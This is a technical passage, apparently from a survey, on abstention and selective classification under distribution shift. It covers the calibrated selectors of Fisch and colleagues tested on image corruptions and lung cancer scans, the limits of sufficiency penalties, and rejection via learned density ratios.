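A final step sets the selector's threshold on unlabelled data, preferably from where the model will be deployed. The loop resembles group DRO, but its "groups" are artificial datasets instead of parts of the population, and the worst case affects only the selector.

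The image tests used corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with types of noise, blur and weather that were absent from the selector's training data. The lung cancer classifier estimated the risk of a diagnosis within six years. Its selector was trained on 6,282 scans from a trial at 33 hospitals, and the test used 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients differed from those in the trial.

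Fisch and colleagues report that their selector reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with common rules such as a confidence threshold. On CIFAR-10, calibration improved under all 15 types of corruption. Abstaining based on some standard outlier scores made calibration worse than not abstaining. The lung results varied more because there were fewer scans.

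In the lung scans, the choice of goal also affected which patients were rejected. A confidence threshold mostly kept patients whose estimated risk was close to zero and rejected a disproportionate share of those who later developed cancer. The trained selector accepted a broader range of risks and rejected relatively fewer of the patients who later developed cancer.

Most of the benefit came from training the selector on varied data, and the worst-case objective contributed little. On CIFAR-10, training on unaltered images improved calibration moderately, and adding perturbations improved it much more. Restricting the updates to the four worst datasets added only a small further gain.

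### Group labels, unseen shifts and average performance

| Method | Group labels | Test on unseen shifts | Effect on average performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency penalty for classification | Training only | None | Accuracy area 4.4 points lower on Adult, otherwise the same or higher |
| Penalties for regression | Training only | None | Error 5% to 16% higher on Crime, lower on Insurance and IHDP |
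| Calibrated selector | None | New image corruptions and a new hospital | Full-coverage accuracy unchanged |

The sufficiency methods need enough examples to fit a separate model for each group, which would be difficult for the rarest identities in Surana's toxicity data. The calibrated selector avoids this requirement but gives no guarantee for any group. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that calibration over all accepted inputs can hide differences between subgroups. Their method also requires someone to design realistic perturbations, and those that suit photographs may not suit other data.

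Sufficiency protects against only some changes in the data. The guarantee still holds if a group becomes more common but the outcome's probability given the representation stays the same. It fails when a spurious correlation changes, because a model can satisfy sufficiency while relying on that correlation. Suppose 90% of patients with a chest drain in the training data have fluid around the lung, and the representation records the drain. A score of 0.9 based on the drain alone may be calibrated on that data, but at a hospital where only half of such patients have fluid, predicting fluid from the drain is wrong half the time.

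The calibrated selector can't reduce accuracy at full coverage because it doesn't alter the classifier, but at lower coverage it could still produce more errors than a confidence threshold. Fisch and colleagues didn't measure error rates. They measured calibration error and the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome). Their selector had the best Brier score, averaged over coverage levels, on all three tasks, though a better Brier score doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

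### Rejection by density ratio

More recent theory connects abstention to distributionally robust optimization. In *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024) start with a fixed classifier and look for an ideal input distribution $Q$ on which the classifier would have a low loss. A penalty keeps $Q$ close to the real distribution $P$. The system then rejects inputs that are much rarer under $Q$ than under $P$.

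When the penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the ratio has a simple form:

$$\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} = \frac{e^{-L(x)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the classifier's expected loss on $x$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Soen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable $\lambda$, reversing the sign of the loss gives the worst-case distribution of robust optimization. The next table applies both formulas to three equally common inputs, with $\lambda = 0.25$.

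| Expected loss | Weight in the ideal distribution | Weight in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 2.05 |

Robust training would put the most weight on the input that the system rejects first. Group DRO's update also multiplies weights by an exponential of the loss, but the weights apply to whole groups rather than individual inputs.

This connection doesn't show that a robustly trained model will abstain well, because the classifier is already fixed. The ratio falls as expected loss rises, so thresholding it gives the same decisions as Chow's rule. If the estimate of expected loss comes from the classifier's own probabilities, thresholding also keeps confident errors. The method needs no group labels, but it doesn't guarantee that abstention helps every group.

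Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, extends the ideal distribution to cover inputs and labels jointly. A purely theoretical result shows that, with suitably matched thresholds, the new rule never rejects an input that the earlier rule accepts. If the loss counts errors, both rules rank inputs in the same order, so they have the same risk-coverage curve.
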